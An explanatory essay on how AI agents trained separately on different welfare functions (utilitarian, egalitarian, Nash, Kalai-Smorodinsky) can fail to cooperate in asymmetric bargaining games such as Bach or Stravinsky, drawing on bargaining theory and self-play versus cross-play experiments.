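# Disagreement over welfare functions among independently trained AI agents

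## Background: games with more than one way to cooperate

AI agents that all aim to cooperate can still fail to do so if they disagree over welfare functions. A welfare function is a rule that scores outcomes for a group as a whole, for instance by adding up what everyone gets or by looking only at whoever gets least. When developers train agents on different rules, the agents can pursue different outcomes, each defensible, and all end up with nothing. The underlying problem comes from bargaining theory and is older than machine learning.

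Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the example of a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so they only have to settle how to split the $4,000. The buyer can get all of it by committing himself to pay no more than $16,000. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so he will refuse any price above $16,000. A seller who knows this can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

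The seller can likewise bind himself to accept no less than $19,000. If one man commits first and the other hears of it in time, the house still sells at the first man's price. But Schelling then supposes that they bargain by letter. Each letter binds its writer when he signs it, but the other man learns of it only when it arrives, so two such letters can cross in the post. "There is then no sale," he writes, although both men wanted one. Schelling assumes that each man knows the other's true price, so ignorance of it does not cause the failure.

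### The running game

A small game strips the sale down to two possible agreements. Two friends want to go to a concert together, cannot reach each other, and must each pick Bach (B) or Stravinsky (S). Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study AI agents with a lopsided version of this game, asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Player 2 picks B | Player 2 picks S |
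|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In each cell, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's. A list of each player's payoff is called a payoff profile. The profile is (4,1) if both players choose Bach, (2,2) if both choose Stravinsky, and (0,0) if they choose different concerts.

An equilibrium is a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. Both matches are equilibria. When both players are at Bach, player 2 would rather be at Stravinsky with player 1, but going there alone would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, the players randomise independently, with player 1 choosing B with probability 2/3 and player 2 choosing B with probability 1/3. They fail to match five times in nine and average about (1.33, 0.67), which is worse for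 both than either match. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which matching gives payoffs of (3,2) and independent randomising only (1.2,1.2).

So an equilibrium can be a poor result for everybody. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In this game, (4,1) and (2,2) are Pareto-optimal, but (0,0) and the randomising equilibrium are not. The disagreement point is what each player receives if they fail to cooperate, which is (0,0) in this game and the lost sale in Schelling's story. A bargaining problem is a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. Here, player 1 prefers to match on B and player 2 prefers to match on S, but each would rather match on the other's favourite than not match at all.

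More outcomes become possible when the players share a coin toss or meet repeatedly. Suppose both see the same fair coin toss and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. Neither gains by going against the coin, because that player would end up at a concert alone, and the average payoffs are (3, 1.5). If each player tossed a separate fair coin instead, they would match only half the time and the average payoffs would drop to (1.5, 0.75).

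In repeated play, taking turns can replace the coin. If the players match on B in a share *p* of the rounds and on S in the rest, their average payoffs are (2 + 2*p*, 2 − *p*). Playing B half the time gives (3,1.5) again, and playing it in one round out of four gives (2.5,1.75). *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft of March 2021 by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, points out that the folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, covers all of these averages. For sufficiently patient players, an average is an equilibrium outcome if each player gets at least what it could secure by itself, whatever the other did. Here player 1 can secure 4/3 and player 2 can secure 2/3, and every average between (4,1) and (2,2) gives both players more than these amounts.

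This extra freedom does not obviously help. The players now have a continuum of candidate agreements instead of two, much like the range of prices for the house. Player 1 prefers *p* closer to 1, and player 2 prefers *p* closer to 0. In the symmetric version of the game, where the two matches give payoffs of (3,2) and (2,3), a fair coin flip resolves the disagreement because its expected payoffs, (2.5,2.5), are equal and have the largest possible total. In the asymmetric version, the coin flip gives (3,1.5), which is neither equal nor the largest total, so it is just one more candidate.

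### Two easier games

Much of the earlier research on cooperation between learning agents used games modelled on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is hard for a different reason, the temptation to defect. With the payoffs in the 2021 draft, two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −3. Defecting is therefore better by one point whatever the other player does. But there is little doubt about what cooperation would look like, and two developers who had never spoken would both identify (−1,−1) as the cooperative outcome.

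The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has other Pareto-optimal outcomes too. For example, player 1 could defect in one round out of four while player 2 kept cooperating, for average payoffs of (−0.75, −1.5). Player 2 would still do better than under constant mutual defection. But no standard that treats the two players alike would recommend this outcome, so (−1, −1) stands out.

In Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, an agreement is hard to reach but easy to keep. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* observes that an agreement needs no policing once reached, because neither player gains by breaking up a match. Repetition can make agreement harder to reach by giving each player a reason to hold out. Suppose the pair is currently matching on B. Player 2 would lose one point in a missed round, but would gain one extra point in every later round if the pair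 then switched to S for good. If player 1 gives in after one missed round, player 2 recovers the loss in the next. Player 1 has the same incentive to hold out for B when the pair is matching on S, with the figures doubled.

In a pure coordination game, the players do not care which match they reach. Both matches have payoffs of (1,1) and a mismatch has payoffs of (0,0), roughly as when drivers must all keep to one side of the road. Players can still fail to coordinate, for example because they cannot talk. But almost any chance to talk solves the problem, because one player can name a side and the other, unlike in the running game, has no reason to object.

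### Agents that meet after training

Stastny and colleagues consider a setting in which several parties, whom they call principals, each train a machine-learning system offline and then release it into an environment where the systems interact. For example, two companies might separately train agents to negotiate on their behalf without ever discussing which of the possible deals the agents should aim for.

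The 2021 draft connects this to the house sale. One of Schelling's buyers is an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. A trained policy is in much the same position, because training has fixed how it trades its developer's interests against those of others, and the developers are not present when two such policies meet. The policy's situation is worse, though, because Schelling's buyer profits from his commitment only if the seller can see it. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that with current methods, an agent's way of deciding which bargains to accept may exist only implicitly in what it has learned, where even its own developer could have trouble reading it. That is closer to the case of the letters that cross in the post. If one developer released its agent well before the other, the second could adapt to the first and the match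 would be safe, but a close race would not leave time for this.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, doubt that developers can rely entirely on a protocol agreed beforehand. Standards for communication between agents exist, but nobody can write one in advance for every situation or enforce one on agents that belong to many different parties. Even with a shared message format, the agents would still have to choose between Bach and Stravinsky.

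The ultimatum game is a human parallel. One person proposes a division of some money, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research in which Western university students offered 42 to 48 percent on average, while average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. People raised in different places seem to learn different ideas of an acceptable split. It is less clear whether they do worse when they play each other. Most studies of mixed pairs find less cooperation, but distrust of strangers would produce the same result.

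### Self-play and cross-play

Researchers test for this problem by changing agents' partners. In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with (for language models, usually a copy of itself). In cross-play, it plays with a partner from a separate training run. Training rewards partners for coordinating with each other, and there are often many ways to do so, so agents from separate runs may learn incompatible ones.

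Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull a lever, and they earn a point if they pull the same one. Two agents that train together soon settle on one lever and score 1 every time. If an agent from one training run plays with an agent from another, their expected score is about 0.1, because nothing distinguishes the lever either run settled on from the others.

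The effect is also large in the card game Hanabi, where players cooperate for a maximum score of 25. They see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed. Agents from the simplest method averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second". Self-play scores barely differed across the four methods, ranging from 23.93 to 24.09, while cross-play scores ranged from 2.52 to 22.07.

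Programs written by language models also coordinate worse with each other than with themselves. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, which works perfectly if both agree on what the light means, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5. Five leading models wrote programs for both roles, with explicit instructions to do well alongside programs by others. Each program averaged 9.75 when paired with itself. Programs by different models averaged −0.51 together, far below the 5 guaranteed by removing the wall, and even two programs written separately by the same model averaged only 2.41.

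Greater capability did not reliably help. When the models acted move by move instead of writing programs, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 percent of trials, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 to 11 percent. Giving all the models the same short text that warned against arbitrary conventions did help. It raised the average between different models' programs to 4.46, mostly because they now took the safe option, which also cut their self-play average to 5.50.

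Language models sometimes fail in self-play too, because they have not practised with copies of themselves. Davidson and colleagues gave 32 models mazes to solve, first alone and then with a copy, with each copy seeing only about half of the map. Nearly all did worse in pairs. Sinishaw and colleagues told thirteen models that they were facing the same model in single-round games. One was a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which identical reasoning does not help if it leads each copy to choose its own favourite concert. On a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 the best joint result, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of the seven types of game but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including Bach or Stravinsky. One small open model, Gemma 4 e4B, scored −0.88 there, close to the worst possible.

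In the lever, Hanabi and cat-and-dog games, the players' interests are identical. The running game adds a conflict of interest to the same mechanism. Suppose one developer's training run settles on B and another's settles on S. In self-play the first pair gets (4,1) and the second gets (2,2). Both results are Pareto-optimal, so neither developer would see anything to fix. If player 1 from the first run is paired with player 2 from the second, one goes to Bach, the other goes to Stravinsky, and they get (0,0). Swapping the roles also gives (0,0). In the lever game, the two developers could have prevented this with a phone call. Here they would have to negotiate, because player 1's developer gives up two points a round by agreeing to Stravinsky, and player 2's developer gives up one by agreeing to Bach.

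## Four welfare functions and what each one chooses

Either developer could defend its agent's choice without favouring its own side. Bach gives the larger total, 5 instead of 4, while Stravinsky leaves the worse-off player with 2 instead of 1. Each reason corresponds to a different welfare function. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) treats such functions as rival normative proposals for how a company that builds a general AI model might split revenue with one that adapts it.

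Stastny and colleagues adapt four welfare functions to learning agents. In the table, *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the players' payoffs, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point. The maxima *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the most each player can get from an agreement that leaves neither below its disagreement payoff. The last two columns give each function's choice in the running game, where playing Bach in a share *p* of the rounds yields payoffs of (2 + 2*p*, 2 − *p*) and disagreement yields (0, 0).

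| Welfare function | Score to maximise | Chosen *p* | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | *V*₁ + *V*₂ | 1 | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of *V*₁ − *d*₁ and *V*₂ − *d*₂ | 0 | (2, 2) |
| Nash | (*V*₁ − *d*₁) × (*V*₂ − *d*₂) | 1/2 | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the smaller of (*V*₁ − *d*₁)/(*m*₁ − *d*₁) and (*V*₂ − *d*₂)/(*m*₂ − *d*₂) | 1/2 | (3, 1.5) |

The total payoff is 4 + *p*, which is largest when the players always choose Bach. The smaller payoff is player 2's, 2 − *p*, which is largest when they never choose Bach. The Nash product, (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*), is 4 at both ends and peaks at 4.5 when *p* = 1/2. For Kalai-Smorodinsky, the maximum payoffs are 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. At *p* = 1/2 each player gets three quarters of its maximum, and changing *p* in either direction would leave one player with a smaller fraction.

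The players can reach the halfway point only if they take turns or flip a shared coin. If they meet once and have no coin, they can only match on (4,1) or (2,2), and both of these functions score the two matches equally. The product is 4 in both, and in each match one player gets its maximum while the other gets half of its maximum. Two agents trained on the same function could therefore still go to different concerts.

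### The case for each function

*Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* discusses the economist John Harsanyi's well-known argument for the utilitarian function. He argued that an impartial judge should choose as if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place, and that a rational judge in that position would maximise the average payoff. In the running game, the average payoff is 2.5 at (4,1), 2.25 at (3,1.5) and 2 at (2,2). According to the March 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues, several early papers on cooperation between reinforcement learners implicitly adopted this function.

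The egalitarian function is close to John Rawls's maximin principle, which judges a society mainly by how well its worst-off members do (Harsanyi, 2008, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*). Moving from Stravinsky to Bach gives player 1 two points and takes one from player 2. Player 1 cannot share its gain, so an egalitarian sees no reason why player 2 should accept the move. The obvious objection is that the size of player 1's gain makes no difference. If Bach gave (400, 1.9), the egalitarian choice would still be (2,2). Experiments often use a softer, inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for unequal payoffs.

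In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) instead asked what two rational, equally skilled and fully informed bargainers should expect to get. He listed conditions that any answer should meet and proved that only the product meets them all. The product can be read as comparing percentage changes in payoffs. Near (3,1.5), a little more Bach raises player 1's payoff by the same percentage as it lowers player 2's, so neither player would gain proportionally more from a move than the other would lose.

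*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) also derives a solution from a model of the negotiation itself. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes a later model of this kind, in which two players take turns making offers until one accepts. As the players become more patient, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. This supports using the Nash function to forecast what rational bargainers would do. It is weaker support for calling the agreement fair, because a bargainer with a poor fallback gets a poor deal.

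In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced one of Nash's conditions and derived a different unique solution. Their function gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gotten, so a player with better prospects gets more. Both solutions are (3,1.5) in the running game, so that game gives no reason to prefer this one to Nash's.

### Ten units and a player who can use five

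Suppose instead that the players divide 10 units of something, and player 2 gets no benefit beyond its fifth unit. If they disagree, both get nothing. The Nash product is largest at (5,5), which is also the egalitarian choice. The most each player could get is 10 for player 1 and 5 for player 2, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice is about (6.67, 3.33), which gives each player two thirds of its maximum. The utilitarian function ranks all divisions that waste nothing equally.

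If player 2 could use all 10 units, the two players would be in identical positions, and both Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky would give (5,5). The main question is whether player 2 should lose 1.67 units because it can no longer use amounts it would not have received anyway.

Nash would say that ruling out other bargains should not change the choice of (5,5). If two people agree that it is fair when everything is possible, they should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the others. Defenders of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution reply that how much a player has conceded depends partly on the options it gives up. At (5,5), player 2 has everything it can use and has conceded nothing, while player 1 has given up half of what it could have had.

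Kıbrıs describes the economist Eric van Damme's procedure for bargainers who disagree about which rule to apply. Each player names a rule and claims what that rule would give it. If the rules conflict, the procedure removes all outcomes that give either player more than its claim, applies both rules to what is left, and repeats. If player 1 names Kalai-Smorodinsky and player 2 names Nash in the ten-unit problem, player 1's claim falls from 6.67 to 5.71, then to 5.33, and continues towards 5, while player 2's claim stays at 5. Van Damme showed that for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to name Nash.

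This procedure does not resolve the disagreement in the running game. If player 1 names the Nash rule and player 2 names the egalitarian rule, player 1 claims 3 and player 2 claims 2. Removing every outcome that gives either player more than they claimed leaves both (3,1.5) and (2,2) available, so every later round produces the same claims. The procedure also needs bargainers who can choose a rule strategically, but training may have fixed an agent's rule before it meets another agent.

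### What the axioms forbid

In this literature, an axiom is a condition that a theorist requires any acceptable rule to meet. Most of the argument over the four functions is about five axioms.

| | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimality | yes | with an added constraint | yes | yes |
| Impartiality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Indifference to utility scale | no | no | yes | yes |
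| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Resource monotonicity | no | without that constraint | no | weaker form only |

The original egalitarian function can violate Pareto-optimality because it selects the largest equal gain. If matching on Stravinsky gave (3,2) instead of (2,2), the function would still choose (2,2), even though player 1 could have one more point without player 2 losing any. Stastny and colleagues avoid this by requiring the outcome to be Pareto-optimal.

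Impartiality requires a rule to make the same choice when the players swap names. Without it, the other conditions would allow some very unattractive rules. Kıbrıs notes, for example, that a dictatorial rule, which gives one party all it can get and the other only its disagreement payoff, satisfies the last three axioms in the table. An agent that puts a private weight on the other player's payoff may also fail impartiality.

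Indifference to utility scale means that the choice must not depend on the units used for each player's payoffs. Doubling all of one player's payoffs should therefore leave *p* unchanged.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the choice to stay the same when unchosen options are removed. Kalai-Smorodinsky violates this in the ten-unit problem. The limit on player 2 removes only divisions that give that player more than 5, but the choice moves from (5,5) to (6.67, 3.33).

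Resource monotonicity requires that no one end up worse off when some payoffs rise and none fall. This matters practically as well as morally, because a party that expects to lose from an improvement has a reason to block it. The utilitarian function violates this requirement if player 2's payoff from Stravinsky rises from 2 to 4. Stravinsky then has the larger total, so player 1's payoff drops from 4 to 2. Under the Nash function, a player can even lose from an improvement in its own payoffs. If player 2's payoff from Bach rises from 1 to 1.4, the value of *p* that maximizes the product moves from 1/2 to 1, and player 2 gets 1.4 instead of 1.5.

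Kalai-Smorodinsky does better in that last case and gives player 2 about 1.63. Stastny and colleagues say it is resource monotonic in general, but Kıbrıs shows that it has only a weaker property, which is that a player does not lose from new options that leave the other player's maximum unchanged. In the ten-unit problem, letting player 2 use all 10 units raises player 2's maximum, and player 1's share falls from 6.67 to 5.

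Only the egalitarian rule in its original, wasteful form passes in full. It fails once we add the constraint that makes it choose Stravinsky when Stravinsky gives (3,2). If a new option of (2.5,2.5) then appears, the rule switches to that option and player 1 loses half a point.

The proofs that single out each function are short, and the ten-unit problem illustrates most of Nash's proof. Without the limit on player 2, the problem is symmetric, so Pareto-optimality and impartiality require (5,5). The limit leaves (5,5) available, so independence of irrelevant alternatives still requires it. In other problems, indifference to scale lets us rescale the payoffs so that the same argument applies. Kalai and Smorodinsky kept the first three axioms and replaced independence with their weaker monotonicity condition.

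The utilitarian and egalitarian functions choose opposite ends of the running game, but they satisfy nearly the same axioms. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* gives a list of axioms, including one about negotiating in stages. The only function that meets all of them is the utilitarian one, restricted to outcomes that leave nobody worse off than disagreement. Replacing a single axiom singles out the egalitarian function instead. So two developers could agree on nearly every principle and still train agents that never match. Stastny and colleagues call the experimental evidence on which function people prefer inconclusive.

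### Units and fallbacks

Whoever writes down the running game's numbers has some freedom to choose the size of a unit of payoff and what counts as disagreement, so the numbers are not purely facts about the players. The next table shows the chosen share of Bach when these change.

| | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
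| Player 2's payoffs doubled | any | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Player 2's payoffs tripled | 0 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Disagreement at (4/3, 2/3) | 1 | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Disagreement at (1, 0) | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 4/7 |
| Disagreement at (0, −1) | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/5 |

In the theory Nash uses, payoff numbers describe one person's preferences between gambles. Player 1's payoffs of 4 and 2 mean that it values a guaranteed match on Stravinsky as much as an even chance between a match on Bach and a mismatch. Payoffs of 40 and 20 would describe the same preferences, so we can't infer from the payoffs that one of player 1's points is worth the same as one of player 2's.

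Multiplying player 2's payoffs by 3 turns the two matches into (4,3) and (2,6). Player 2 now loses three points a round at Bach compared with Stravinsky, while player 1 still gains only two, so the utilitarian choice moves to Stravinsky. The egalitarian choice moves toward Bach, because player 2 now looks better off at Stravinsky, and it stops at *p* = 0.8, where both get 3.6. With a multiplier of 4, the two functions would swap their original choices, with the egalitarian always at Bach and the utilitarian always at Stravinsky. The Nash product triples everywhere, so its peak stays at *p* = 1/2, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky fractions do not change.

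Agents that share a welfare function can therefore still clash. Suppose both developers train utilitarian agents, but player 1's developer uses the original numbers and player 2's developer uses the tripled ones. Player 1 chooses Bach and player 2 Stravinsky, so they get (0,0) every time. Two egalitarian agents with the same difference in scale would do only slightly better. If player 1 always chose Stravinsky and player 2 chose it in one round out of five, they would average 0.4 each on the original scale. Developers may well scale rewards differently for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as making training more stable.

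Doubling player 2's payoffs changes the matches to (4,2) and (2,4). This game is symmetric, and all four functions accept an even split of the rounds. The running game is therefore asymmetric only in its units. A function that ignores the units must treat it as symmetric and choose *p* = 1/2, which is why Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agree on that value. The utilitarian and egalitarian functions choose differently from them, and from each other, only because both treat payoffs as comparable between players.

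Whether that is reasonable depends on whether anyone can make such comparisons. Harsanyi thinks people make them all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He accepts that these judgments are often wrong, especially across cultures, but argues that a mistaken judgment can still be meaningful. He also distinguishes two kinds of comparison. Adding up payoffs requires comparable differences, while Rawls's principle requires comparable levels to identify who is worst off. The egalitarian function in the table compares gains over disagreement, so it needs a common unit but no common zero.

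Money can supply the common unit. In Schelling's house sale, the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions all set the price at $18,000, where buyer and seller each gain $2,000, while the utilitarian function scores every price the same. This assumes that each man values every extra dollar equally. So agents that bargain over prices may have less to disagree about than agents that bargain over, say, what to build.

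Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky ignore the units of a player's utility, but their choices still depend on the player's attitude to risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. When both sides are neutral about risk, each function sets the tariff at 0.5. When the candidate becomes more cautious, the tariff falls to about 0.33 under Nash and 0.38 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, which gives the candidate a reason to hide its caution. Two developers who both chose Nash could still train incompatible agents if they modelled the candidate's caution differently.

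The disagreement point raises similar problems. A developer could reasonably use what each player can secure by itself, (4/3, 2/3), instead of the (0,0) from a failed match. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky would stay at 1/2, but the egalitarian choice would move from 0 to 2/9, because at (2,2) player 1 would gain only 2/3 from the agreement while player 2 would gain 4/3.

If player 1 has an alternative worth 1 when the players fail to match, all four functions give different answers. Player 1 now loses less from a failure, so every function except the utilitarian one gives Bach a larger share of the rounds. Suppose two agents both maximise the Nash product, but one assumes a disagreement point of (0,0) and the other (1,0). The first would aim for Bach in half the rounds and the second in three quarters, so they would fail to match in at least a quarter of the rounds, however they ordered them.

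The utilitarian formula does not include the disagreement point, so it can recommend a deal that one party would be better off refusing. If player 2 could get 1.5 without an agreement, the utilitarian choice would still be (4,1). Kıbrıs notes that this can be fixed by considering only outcomes that leave nobody below their disagreement payoff, which here moves the choice to (3,1.5).

The drawback of sensitivity to the disagreement point is that it rewards threats. If player 1 can arrange for player 2 to lose a point when they fail to agree, the disagreement point becomes (0,−1) and the Nash choice moves to (4,1). The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky choices also move in player 1's favour, but not as far. The threat doesn't affect the utilitarian choice, but player 2 could shift that choice to the outcome it prefers by convincing everyone that its payoffs should count triple.

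## What normative disagreement is, and why it makes cooperation fail

Suppose one developer trains an agent on the utilitarian welfare function and another trains an agent on the egalitarian one. In the running example, the first agent goes to Bach, the second goes to Stravinsky, and both get a payoff of 0. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when separately trained agents follow inconsistent welfare functions, as these two do.

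The March 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues gives a precise test for whether two welfare functions are inconsistent. Suppose player 1 follows a policy that is best under one function and player 2 follows a policy that is best under the other. The functions are inconsistent in that game if every such pairing produces an outcome that could be better for one player without making the other worse off. Inconsistency therefore depends on the game as well as the functions. The same two agents would cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where constant mutual cooperation is best under both functions.

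Stastny and colleagues then sort coordination problems by how much the players need a welfare function. In a pure coordination game they don't need one, because any match suits both equally well. In a symmetric bargaining problem their preferences conflict, but every attainable payoff profile (*a*, *b*) has an attainable mirror image (*b*, *a*), which gives them a natural compromise. In an asymmetric bargaining problem, some attainable profiles have no attainable mirror image. Welfare functions can still rule out some outcomes, but different welfare functions may select different outcomes from the rest. The classification assumes that one point of payoff means the same for both players, since the game used as the running example is asymmetric only because of the units its payoffs are measured in.

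### Why a fair coin works only in the symmetric game

Stastny and colleagues say that every impartial welfare function recommends the shared fair coin in the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. An impartial function doesn't depend on which player gets which payoff, so it scores the two matches, (3,2) and (2,3), equally. If it also never scores an average of two outcomes below both of them, the coin scores at least as high as either match.

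An impartial welfare function doesn't necessarily rate the coin as highly as the matches. One that counted only the best-off player's payoff would score each match at 3 and the coin at 2.5. All four standard functions rate the coin at least as highly as either match. The utilitarian function rates them equally, because every mixture of the two matches has a total payoff of 5, so two utilitarian agents from separate training runs could still settle on different concerts. All developers could accept the coin as a solution, but their agents won't necessarily find it by themselves.

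In the running game, there is no (1,4) outcome to match (4,1), so a coin flip would have to mix (4,1) with (2,2). Impartiality is no reason to score those two outcomes equally. The utilitarian function therefore selects the (4,1) concert over the coin flip, and the egalitarian function selects the (2,2) concert. Only the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions still select the coin flip.

### Failures that look similar

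Some stubborn demands cannot be justified by an impartial principle. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with matches of (15,10) and (1,11), where player 2 prefers the second match by one point. Swapping the players in (1,11) gives (11,1), which an impartial function must score the same. Both players do better under (15,10) than under (11,1), so any impartial function that favours improvements for everyone must rank (15,10) above (1,11). The same test does not settle the running example, because (4,1) is better than (2,2) for one player and worse for the other.

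If this game is repeated, the egalitarian function is highest when the players choose (1,11) in a third of the rounds, because both then average 10.33, slightly more than the 10 that player 2 gets from constant (15,10). Player 1 would give up an average of 4.67 points a round so that player 2 could gain a third of a point. Player 2 therefore has an egalitarian case for demanding (1,11) in some rounds, but no principled case for demanding it in every round.

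A demand that matches a principle can also be selfish. If player 1 insists on Bach, it may be maximising the total or it may just want its 4 points. Swapping the roles would show which. As player 2, a utilitarian agent would still choose Bach and get 1 point, while a selfish agent would now insist on Stravinsky. This test doesn't detect a developer who knows which role its agent will have and picks whichever impartial function gives that role the most points.

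Defection differs from normative disagreement because the defector gains from it, whereas a player who goes to a different concert gets nothing. The threat of punishment can deter a defector, but a partner that follows a different impartial principle isn't trying to take advantage of anyone, so punishing it may only add to the losses. Stastny and colleagues argue that agents should treat the two cases differently and report that some of the agents they trained did not.

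Miscoordination between indifferent partners, as in the lever game, is easier to repair because neither player loses anything by adopting the other's choice.

Agents can also clash because they disagree about facts. Suppose two agents are both utilitarian, but one wrongly believes that player 2 would get 4 from Stravinsky. That agent expects a total of 6 from Stravinsky, so it avoids Bach. Better information would end this dispute, but a utilitarian and an egalitarian can agree on every payoff and still choose different concerts. Stastny and colleagues set factual disputes aside by assuming that all agents have the same correct model of the game.

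The boundary is less clear when evidence is scarce. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one player believes its threat is credible and the other thinks it is a bluff. Many starting beliefs about such things are reasonable, and which ones an agent has could depend on accidents of training, such as its random initial weights. The Center thinks these differences could persist because the agents' observations of each other may fit several explanations.

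### A flawed measure of disagreement

Stastny and colleagues suggest in passing that one could measure the degree of disagreement in a game by the gap between the maximum utilitarian score and the maximum egalitarian score. In the running game, this gap is 5 − 2 = 3.

The measure can indicate disagreement where there is none. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with mutual cooperation at (−1,−1), the largest total payoff is −2 and the largest minimum payoff is −1, so the gap is 1 even though both functions choose the same outcome. In a pure coordination game where every match gives (100,100), the gap is 100.

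It can also miss real disagreement. If we subtract 3 from every payoff in the running game, the matches become (1,−2) and (−1,−1) and a mismatch gives (−3,−3). This doesn't change the players' preferences, and the two functions still select different concerts. But the largest total and the largest minimum are now both −1, so the gap is 0.

The measure is flawed because it subtracts a minimum from a sum, and these are different kinds of score. A better measure would be the fraction of its best score that each function loses when the players choose the outcome that maximizes the other, counting payoffs as gains over the disagreement payoffs. In the running game, choosing Stravinsky lowers the utilitarian score by a fifth from its maximum, and choosing Bach lowers the egalitarian score by half. Both losses are zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and subtracting 3 from every payoff doesn't change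 them. This measure still leaves out how bad a mismatch would be for the players.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for expecting normative disagreement to cause failures has four premises:

1. Several welfare functions are reasonable.
2. In some games, these functions select different equilibria.
3. Developers choose their functions separately.
4. Policies trained on different functions do not fit together.

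Each of the four functions violates at least one axiom that some theorists find compelling. This makes it hard to reject premise 1 by arguing that a single function is correct and that careful developers would all find it, since it is unclear what would bring them to the same answer. Human bargainers haven't converged either. *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) found that people avoided equal earnings when another outcome was better for both. When equal earnings were Pareto-optimal, a large proportion of pairs still chose an unequal outcome with a larger total. People seem to agree about avoiding waste but not about how to trade equality against the total.

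Premise 2 would be much weaker if the players could make payments to each other. In the running game, player 1 could go to Bach and then give 1.5 points to player 2, leaving both with 2.5. This outcome is acceptable under all four functions, because it has the largest total, minimum and product, and gives both players the same fraction of their maximum.

This objection is strong for agents that bargain over money. It is weaker when the benefits can't be transferred, or when player 2 must trust player 1 to pay after the concert, which brings back the temptation to defect. Payments also don't settle which outcome counts as disagreement. If player 1 had a fallback worth 1, the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions would all give (3,2) instead of (2.5,2.5), so agents that made different assumptions about the fallback could still clash.

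One objection to premise 3 is that developers could agree on a welfare function before they train anything. This is easiest when they don't know which role their agents will have. If each role is equally likely, a developer expects a payoff of 2.5 when both agents choose Bach and 2 when both choose Stravinsky, so both developers prefer Bach. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues similarly that, with advanced AI, today's developers may find it easier to agree than their better-informed successors would, because they can't easily foresee whom an arrangement would favour. This doesn't help when one company always sells and the other always buys, because each already knows its agents' role.

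Even agreeing on a welfare function may not be enough for cooperation. According to the 2021 draft, full coordination on how to train the agents will probably become intractable as systems grow more complex, and the Center notes that even identical training procedures can produce incompatible agents. Developers might still make their agents compatible without planning to, by adjusting successive releases until the agents work together or by buying the same bargaining module from a third party. That seems more likely for commercial agents that interact every day than for systems whose first serious negotiation is also their most important.

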